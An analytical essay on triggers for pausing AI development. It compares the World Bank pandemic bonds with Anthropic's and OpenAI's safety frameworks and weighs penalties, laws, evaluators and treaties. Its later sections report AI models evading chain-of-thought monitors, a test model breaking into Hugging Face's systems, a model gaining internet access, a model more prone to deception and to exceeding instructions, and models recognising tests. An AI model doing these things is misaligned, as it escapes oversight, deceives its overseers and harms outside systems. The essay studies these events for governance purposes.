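The bonds counted covid as starting on 31 December 2019, so they could not pay out until late March. On 9 April AIR ruled that growth in the eligible countries was not yet exponential, although covid had killed more than 100,000 people worldwide, as the Gulf Times reported. A week later it found that the outbreak met every condition. On 27 April, almost 17 weeks after that start date, the fund allocated 64 countries $195.84 million, the most it could pay for a coronavirus. The insurers' share arrived in April, but the $132.5 million from the bonds was not due until 15 May,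 according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020).

The bonds had already failed to pay out for an Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 and killed almost 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, because too few people died in any second country. A separate cash fund controlled by a committee paid $61.4 million towards that outbreak and an earlier one. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation, calculated that the cost of responding to Ebola in 2014 rose about a hundredfold in roughly the time the bonds needed to pay out.

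In *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped*, Alloway (2020) quotes Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, who argued that the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payout less likely, because investors would otherwise have wanted even more interest. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, thought the bank didn't need insurance for such small sums and compared it to "me insuring my toaster". The bank did not renew the scheme.

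The World Bank's figures are a partial defence. The world's poorest countries had only 0.62 per cent of reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions, so the money was arguably early for them. But countries that test few people report few cases. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) also cites an argument that the money would have done most good before the virus reached these countries.

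The scheme did work in one respect, since AIR's ruling was final, the investors lost their money, and nobody had to persuade a donor. AI companies that judge their own thresholds lack the protection of a final outside ruling. A plan with a slow trigger may therefore need a faster trigger rather than full discretion. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance fund announced within hours that it would pay, because its trigger depended mainly on the earthquake's magnitude, which scientists could measure immediately.

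### A sample trigger

In this invented example, we assume an AI becomes dangerous when it can complete a simulated cyberattack that would take a skilled person 40 hours. The length of attack it can complete doubles every four months, and the safeguards take eight months to build. Monthly testing can delay detection by another month, so the trigger should be set nine months before the dangerous level, at about 8 hours.

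1. Every month an outside tester measures the longest attack that each of the company's models, including unreleased ones, can complete half the time.
2. The trigger takes effect when a model can complete 8-hour attacks, or when the fastest doubling time of the past year would bring it to 40 hours within nine months, whichever comes first.
3. A missing or inconclusive test has the same effect.
4. The tester informs the board and the regulator within two days, and the company can't overrule the result.
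5. Within 14 days the company starts weekly tests and limits who can copy the model's weights.
6. Within eight months it has security and misuse filters that outside attackers have failed to break in a month of trying.
7. If these safeguards are late, or a model reaches 40 hours first, the company stops training stronger models. It also withholds or withdraws any model at the dangerous level until the safeguards pass.
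8. If two independent tests later put the model below 4 hours, the measures in clause 5 end.

If the doubling time fell to two months, clause 2 would lower the threshold to just under two hours. The questions below can help judge this or any other trigger.

| Question | Pandemic bonds | Sample trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Would two people with the same data agree on whether to act? | Yes: a firm applied written rules | Mostly, though some testers get more out of a model than others |
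| Can anyone detect the condition before the harm? | No: it required 250 deaths | Yes, if the simulated attacks resemble real ones |
| Is there time to measure, decide and act? | No: the wait alone was 12 weeks | Yes, unless progress speeds up after the warning |
| What happens if the evidence is unclear? | No payment | The company must act |
| Can those who would lose by acting influence the decision? | Investors' interests shaped the terms but not the ruling | The company can't overrule the tester, but may be paying it |
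| Are money and staff ready? | The money was, but there was little of it | Only if the company funds them beforehand |
| What happens if the response is late? | The bank could spend other money first | Training of stronger models stops |
| Can anyone reverse a false alarm? | No: countries keep the money | Yes, with two further tests |

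## What happened when AI companies reached their own triggers

Anthropic and OpenAI had both published triggers by the end of 2023, and both have since had to act on them. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it couldn't rule out that a new model had reached a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In August 2026 OpenAI had the same kind of doubt about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Because the rules were public beforehand, anyone can compare the companies' actions with their promises.

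### Anthropic's first two years

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to replace its ASL-2 safeguards with the stricter ASL-3 set, which covered both misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic also committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them.

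Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It later explained that it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away (Anthropic, 2026). Waiting until it knew more was reasonable, but someone had to finish the definitions before a model required them.

Anthropic hoped the policy would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would copy the policy. It also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected to need their help at the highest levels, because one company probably can't protect a model from a determined state.

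After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy and found some lapses, which it listed in the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had not used basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The company judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush them. This may have improved the tests, but it also let a model go twice as long without one.

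The review also found that Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer its 2023 policy called for. The buffer meant that a model judged safe should still be below the threshold after Anthropic had scaled it up sixfold. If computing power grows fourfold a year, that gives about 15 months of warning, or less once better training methods are counted. Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. It had relied on rough predictions instead.

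In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic says it built increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the policy, at a reasonable cost to the business. The trigger did roughly what its designers wanted, because the safeguards were ready when the company needed them.

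However, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard earlier that month, on 14 May. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, it also excluded other sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal the weights. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but a company that writes its own standard can always make it easier to meet as the deadline approaches. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether such a change clarifies the standard or weakens it.

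### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic never established that its models could help a novice build a weapon. By February 2026, the models were passing most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could not use these tests to make a strong case that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

The company looked for better evidence and supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This makes it much easier for a slow study to justify tightening safeguards than relaxing them. A finding that a model is dangerous probably applies to its successors as well, so it is still useful a year later, but a finding that a model is safe is very weak evidence about the newer model the company is now selling.

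Anthropic had a similar difficulty with one of its thresholds for AI research, which it defined in March 2025 as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". For a model over the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold. Writing a report every time is probably better than arguing about each model, since a report is less burdensome than a pause.

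Anthropic says that in each unclear case it took the cautious option and applied the safeguards. A company that can't rule out that its model is dangerous has a good reason to spend its own money on a classifier, but a much weaker argument for asking a competitor to do the same or a legislature to pass a law. Anthropic concluded that its thresholds had done little to create agreement about the risks.

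### Anthropic drops the commitment to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the commitment to pause. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because its tests were too ambiguous to make a convincing public case, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels. As an example of the last problem, it cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

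Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to satisfy, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe.

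In place of the old commitments, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals. It calls the goals non-binding but will publicly grade itself on them. Every three to six months it also publishes a report on the overall risk from its models, including the gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though in February no existing model was capable enough to require a review.

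The change has a reasonable defence. Anthropic publicly announced and explained it before reaching the levels concerned, and a promise that nobody can keep doesn't protect anyone. Anthropic also says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. Rewriting its own policy did not undo theirs, or the laws that had drawn on such policies.

But under the old policy, Anthropic was already supposed to pause if safeguards turned out to be impossible. The commitment would therefore have mattered most if, as the argument goes, Anthropic couldn't build the safeguards alone. In their analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund noted that the new policy specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability. Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for going back on its commitments. If a company can withdraw a promise before it becomes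 hard to keep, outsiders have less reason to rely on the next one.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times that spring:

- Version 3.1, on 2 April, made clear that the company could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. It also clarified that the threshold for AI research referred to doubling the overall rate of AI progress, and not to doubling researchers' productivity.
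- Version 3.2, on 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, ask for an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.2 matters most to anyone relying on the policy, because it gives some power to people who don't run the company. The clarification about pausing adds much less, since a company can pause without a policy that says so.

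### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's written rules were stricter. The December 2023 version allowed OpenAI to keep developing a model only if its remaining risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, distinguished High from Critical capabilities. Models with High capabilities need strong safeguards before release, and those with Critical capabilities also need them during development because they could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

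OpenAI's framework classed a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualified if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified them, but expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

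The 2025 version also made the rules more flexible. One clause allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival had already released a similarly dangerous model (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. An internal safety group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

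On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

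On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and that the public would get only limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company would not give a release date. It released the model two days later.

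OpenAI needed less than four weeks to resolve its doubt, whereas Anthropic was still unsure about biology nine months after activating its safeguards. The main reason is probably that hacking ability is easier to test than biological ability. Nobody can safely ask a model to help make a real pathogen, but an expert can give it a real browser, ask it to break in, and see immediately whether it has succeeded. Astra scored 100 per cent on an existing test of this kind. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra found two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

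OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and the published evidence covers a few well-defended programs, including a browser and an operating system. It chose the cautious interpretation, as Anthropic had.

### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached the Critical level or is forecast to reach it. OpenAI seems to have met this requirement, since it began adding safeguards within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

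It is less clear whether OpenAI met the requirement to halt. It stopped the Astra work that didn't meet its new controls and continued the work that did. If those controls were the Critical standard, this was allowed, because the halt applied only until OpenAI had specified one. But on 18 August OpenAI was still defining and introducing the new security requirements, while some training and testing of Astra went on. A strict reader would say OpenAI slowed down when the rule required it to stop, while a more generous one would point out that OpenAI had not yet confirmed the level. The rule is flawed because its wording supports both readings.

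OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but it was still rewriting it eleven days after its warning about Astra. This is hard to blame on lack of notice, because OpenAI had released its first model with High cyber capabilities in February, six months earlier. In effect, the High threshold was an early warning for the Critical one. OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch in between, so it used some of that time, but it had not written down what it would require of a Critical model.

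OpenAI justified the release by arguing that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the test in its framework. It had some evidence for this. In tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added classifiers and monitoring in case the model failed to refuse. It warned that the system would sometimes interrupt users' legitimate work.

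OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports, however, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. One of the main safeguards therefore weakened at the same time as the capabilities that set off the trigger arrived. OpenAI thinks the risk is limited because Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall.

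In a separate test, researchers gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. The zone of ambiguity therefore applies to safeguards as well as capabilities, and at this point the framework leaves the decision to the people who want to release the model.

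### Pauses that no threshold had called for

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when it broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped some work, though no threshold in its framework listed such an event as a reason to stop. After the incident, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests.

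The incident and the Astra finding came so close together that it is hard to tell which caused the slowdown. OpenAI gave both as reasons on 18 August, and told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But in September it described the two-week training pause as a response to the incident. The framework may therefore have contributed less to the slowdown than the order of announcements suggests.

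| Prompt | What OpenAI stopped | Had a capability threshold called for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, summer 2026 | Some use of models in research, then two weeks of reinforcement learning | No |
| Doubt about Astra, August | Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Yes |
| Both of these | Its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Partly |
| A research model gained limited internet access, September | Training and testing of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | No |
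| Poor results in alignment tests, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training in September. OpenAI had restarted its largest run under tighter controls less than a month earlier, so those controls had not closed every route to the internet.

OpenAI had anticipated this type of danger in its framework, writing in 2025 that a model with High cyber capabilities might get past sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated environment) and so undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. But it treated this as something to measure with tests, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a cybersecurity test. Realistic tests settle questions about cyber capabilities quickly, but they also give a model the tools and instructions to attack something. A trigger that calls for such a test should therefore require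 strong safeguards before the test starts, not just after the results are in.

The model that broke into Hugging Face was not being monitored, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, as saying afterwards, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." OpenAI later tested the safeguards it used on its released models at the time, and believes they would have prevented the breach. If so, the company already had an adequate response but had tied it to the wrong condition, which was how dangerous it expected a model to be.

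OpenAI's new monitoring depends less on such expectations. Detectors monitor the internal activity of every model at least as capable as Sol whenever it trains or is tested with tools. If they find a likely violation of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This trigger is well written because it sets a deadline and puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It also doesn't require anyone to predict which capability will cause trouble, though people still have to decide what counts as a violation. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

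OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under such a rule, a developer would have to justify continuing even if its models had reached no threshold.

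The same day, news emerged that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. The public does not know who could have lowered the bar.

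### Which parts of the design worked

The conditions worked fairly well for the dangers they described. Chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks did become serious concerns, and both companies acted on doubt without waiting for proof. The conditions did not cover what models might do during testing, which caused OpenAI's most abrupt pauses. The tests were good enough to settle the question in cybersecurity but not in biology, and planners should probably expect inconclusive tests wherever the real experiment would be too dangerous to run.

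The most useful response was the one that a company had described in detail and built beforehand. Both companies had planned to write the responses for their highest levels later, when they knew more. When those levels came closer, OpenAI wrote its requirements within weeks while part of the work continued, and Anthropic withdrew the commitment that would have applied if it had no adequate safeguards. A response left for later should have a deadline. For instance, OpenAI could have required itself to publish its Critical standard before releasing any High model.

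The promises were the weakest part because each company could, without penalty, interpret its own rule, judge its own evidence and rewrite the text. It is also unclear how much the promises changed the companies' behavior. Anthropic credits its policy with making it build better safeguards, which is plausible but hard to check. OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026 when no threshold required it, so it might have slowed Astra even without a framework.

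## Making a commitment hold under competition

A company may sincerely promise to pause at a dangerous level of capability and still prefer to carry on when one of its models gets there. Economists call this time inconsistency. The best plan today stops being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened in between. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, it will want to protect them. People foresee this and build, so the government ends up paying for dams that wouldn't have been needed if it had been unable to change its mind.

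Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their choices. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend money to a corporation they couldn't sue. Similarly, if nobody can hold an AI company to a promise to pause, its rivals and legislators have little reason to rely on the promise.

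### When keeping the promise pays

Suppose a company has promised to pause training at a certain threshold, and pausing costs it 10. The pause is worth 30 to the company if its rivals also pause, because everyone gains time to build safeguards, but only 4 if they don't. If q is the chance that the rivals follow, pausing is worth

30q + 4(1 − q) − 10 = 26q − 6,

and carrying on is worth 0. Keeping the promise therefore pays only if q is above 6/26, or about 23 per cent. If breaking the promise costs the company 3, the figure falls to 3/26, or about 12 per cent. With a penalty above 6, the company would pause even if it was sure that no rival would follow.

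Suppose everyone knows from the start that q is only 10 per cent, so keeping the promise will lose the company 3.4. The promise may still be worth making if it brings a benefit of 5, for instance because good researchers join the company or legislators put off a stricter law. Promising and then pausing is worth 1.6 overall, which is better than never promising. But once the company has the 5, it does better still by carrying on. If the researchers and legislators expect this, they won't give it the 5. The company would therefore gain from an inescapable penalty of 3.5 for breaking the promise, since that is more than the 3.4 it loses by pausing.

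Companies also break promises because they have learned something new. If q falls from 60 to 10 per cent because a rival has just said it will never pause, the company has a better excuse than one that gave in to a temptation it could have foreseen. Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened, as with Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause.

The example leaves out the customers a company might take from its rivals by carrying on while they pause. If carrying on is then worth 24, the company won't pause voluntarily even when it is certain that the others will, because pausing is worth only 20. Only a penalty of more than 4 would make pausing the better choice. Confidence that rivals will pause may therefore not be enough without a penalty for carrying on.

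### Publication and outside evaluators

A company that breaks a published promise may lose staff and public trust, but nobody knows how large this penalty is. Mengesha suggests adding bonds or insurance to the proposed registry of response plans, so that a company would forfeit money if it failed to act on its own declared trigger. A bond of 3 would have the same effect as the penalty in the example, and everyone could see its size beforehand. Like the pandemic bonds, it would need an outside judge whose ruling was final. It would also make a badly set trigger cost more, and Mengesha warns that false alarms already create pressure to relax standards.

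A penalty matters only if somebody discovers the breach. If the penalty is P and outsiders discover a breach with chance d, the company keeps its promise when

q > (6 − dP)/26.

With a penalty of 10 and a 30 per cent chance of discovery, the result is still 12 per cent. If the chance of discovery rises above 60 per cent, the company will pause regardless of what it expects its rivals to do.

This is the main argument for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its employees. Amodei proposed them in the September 2026 essay on pacing and committed Anthropic to accepting them whether or not its rivals did. Karpf (2026) quotes the proposal in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. If every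 company had them, each could also learn whether the others had really paused, which would raise q.

Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for the evaluators. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators on much lower pay might soon apply for one, while those on similar pay would depend on the industry they were checking. Karpf expects them to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke.

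The objection about revocable access seems the most serious, because a company has most reason to remove its evaluators when they are about to find a breach. A contract could reduce the problem by letting evaluators announce publicly that they had lost access. Legal backing would also help, but evaluators could still defer to the companies. In 2009 a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its bank supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, even though they had legal authority over them. Paying evaluators from a levy on all AI companies, and moving them between companies every year or two, might keep them more independent.

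Under the White House accord, six companies will hire outside auditors, but the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes companies publish their own rules and follow them. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it decides whether to release a model. The law itself doesn't set any thresholds or responses. A company can also rewrite its framework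 if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could lawfully weaken a promise to pause by requiring itself only to consider pausing.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is about eight minutes of revenue at the rate Anthropic was earning in September 2026. The law probably does more to prevent quiet breaches than open ones. It may also discourage companies from making firm promises, since a company that promises little is less likely to commit a violation.

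In June 2025, New York's legislature went further by passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

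The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to fixing a response. Companies that sign it agree to define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier their model has not reached, and to describe the safeguards for each. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. But each company writes its own tiers and decides what is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's underlying duties apply to every company that sells such models in the EU. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue, which is a much stronger deterrent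 than $1 million.

A legislature could instead write both the threshold and the response into law. *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, a Financial Times article by a Penn State law professor, proposes passing laws now that take effect automatically at set benchmarks, such as raising unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich if job losses mount. Courts would settle disputes about whether a benchmark had been reached, and legislators could still amend the law. American states already have trigger laws on Medicaid, rent control and abortion. Several abortion bans took effect soon after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, although some states had passed them more than 15 years earlier. Judges suspended some of the bans while they heard challenges, even though the triggering condition was very easy to recognise. A dispute about whether a model had reached a dangerous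 level could take much longer to settle, so an AI law would need to state what the company must do while the case is in court.

### Thresholds shared by rivals

OpenAI has asked for rules that bind its competitors as well. In September 2026, its head of global affairs called on Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements for the few laboratories that build the most capable systems, and also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* outlined a way to link national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports.

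OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, is more specific. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argues that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause in September.

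Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the post, Downes (2026) calls their proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because a limit that moves can still bind a company if somebody else decides when it moves. But if the companies decide together, they may all find it convenient to loosen the limit at the same time.

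OpenAI suggests perplexity as the common measure. Mowshowitz supports publishing it but points out that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. For example, if one model has a loss of 1.5 per token and its tokens average four characters, while another has a loss of 1.7 and its tokens average five, their losses per character are 0.375 and 0.34. The second model predicts text better despite its higher loss per token. Measuring loss per character corrects for the difference in tokens, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on. A company that had reached the limit could also continue to improve its model with reinforcement learning, and perplexity doesn't measure those improvements.

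The post also proposes that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is closer to the real concern, but two models with the same perplexity may differ a lot in how easy they are to monitor. A better rule would probably use perplexity to decide when a company must prove that it can monitor a model, and have outsiders judge the proof.

Even a somewhat arbitrary number may help companies coordinate. Mengesha cites experiments modeled on climate change in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know exactly how much was enough, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. With a published limit, each company at least knows what the others have agreed to do. Companies would also need legal advice, because an agreement among competitors to hold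 back their products might break American antitrust law unless the government approved it.

### A conditional treaty

An agreement among American companies does not bind their Chinese rivals. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (Otto, 2024) presents a plan from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, for a treaty that would include at least the United States and China. The signatories would carry on as normal until humans came too close to losing control of AI, and would then halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders. Otto expects that once the most powerful countries had signed, they would want to verify one another's compliance and stop uncontrollable AI from being built elsewhere.

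The public AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, China and other countries would decide how close is too close. One reader objected that this leaves the crucial detail to others, and Otto agreed that much is still missing. The institutes are independent of AI companies, as Otto notes, but not of governments that may want to win a race. The treaty would also need to settle what happens when the institutes disagree. Any one government could block the halt if all the institutes had to agree, but if one was enough, a government could use its institute to stop a rival.

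Developers could continue to train general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 per cent a year, a figure Otto takes from nuclear reactors. Nobody could show this from experience, because even if the risk stayed constant, establishing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 150,000 years of running comparable models without an accident. Nuclear engineers estimate a reactor's risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but no one has a comparable model of how AI systems fail.

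| Device | Who decides that the condition holds | Who can waive it | What breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published promise | The company | The company | Reputation |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, though evaluators may contradict it | The company, which may also end their access | Reputation, with a better chance of discovery |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The company, under its own framework | The company, by publishing a revision and its reasons | Up to $1 million; in New York, $3 million for later violations |
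| EU code | The company, with the Commission supervising | The company can revise its tiers but not its duties under the AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Conditional treaty | National AI safety institutes | Not settled | Not settled |

### Rules written in ignorance

A wrong rule does more harm the more firmly it binds. Suppose a law passed in 2024 had required companies to stop work on any model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software. Astra can do this, and defenders need the same ability to repair their systems. Lehane cites Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which the best models can help defenders before attackers have anything similar. Such a law would have used up some of that period.

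People who prefer discretion can point to many cases like this. People who prefer binding rules can reply that a company under competitive pressure will make mistakes too, mostly by skipping pauses it should take. In the worked example, an unnecessary pause loses 10, while wrongly skipping a joint pause loses a net benefit of 20. A binding rule is then better unless it demands unnecessary pauses more than twice as often as the company would wrongly skip necessary ones. If skipping a pause could lead to a permanent catastrophe, the rule could be wrong far more often and still be better.

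The argument for discretion is strongest when the response was written long before the danger and nobody has updated it. That is a reason to review rules often, but not to let the company review them alone on the day they apply. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could pass rules for economic policy that took effect only after two years, so that no government could change them for a quick gain. Two years is too long for AI, but a company could promise to delay any weakening of its policy by six months and put improvements into effect immediately.

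### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets someone suspend a rule in circumstances that its writers did not foresee. Any finite penalty works a bit like one. In the example, a penalty of 3 lets the company break its promise whenever keeping it would cost more than 3. Ideally the penalty would equal the harm that breaking the promise does to other people, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. When breaking the promise could cause the worst harms, someone outside the company should therefore have to approve the escape.

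Victorian Britain had a fairly successful arrangement of this kind. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 limited how many banknotes the Bank of England could issue without gold to back them. In the financial panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government wrote to the Bank allowing it to exceed the limit and promising to ask Parliament to protect it from the legal consequences. The Bank had to charge a high interest rate while using this permission, which discouraged anyone who didn't urgently need the money. In 1847 and 1866 the letter calmed the panic without the Bank having to exceed the limit. The Bank could not suspend the limit itself, and the limit applied again after each panic. The arrangement's weakness was that bankers could reasonably expect a third letter after the first two.

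AI companies' escape clauses are much looser. OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival's release entitles it to lower its own safeguards. Mengesha notes that a similar clause at Anthropic relaxes a commitment without improving anyone's ability to limit the harm. If every company has such a clause, one careless release could lower standards everywhere. In its statement of principles, OpenAI also promises to be open about when, how and why those principles change. This is useful, but a company can nearly always write a plausible explanation for a change.

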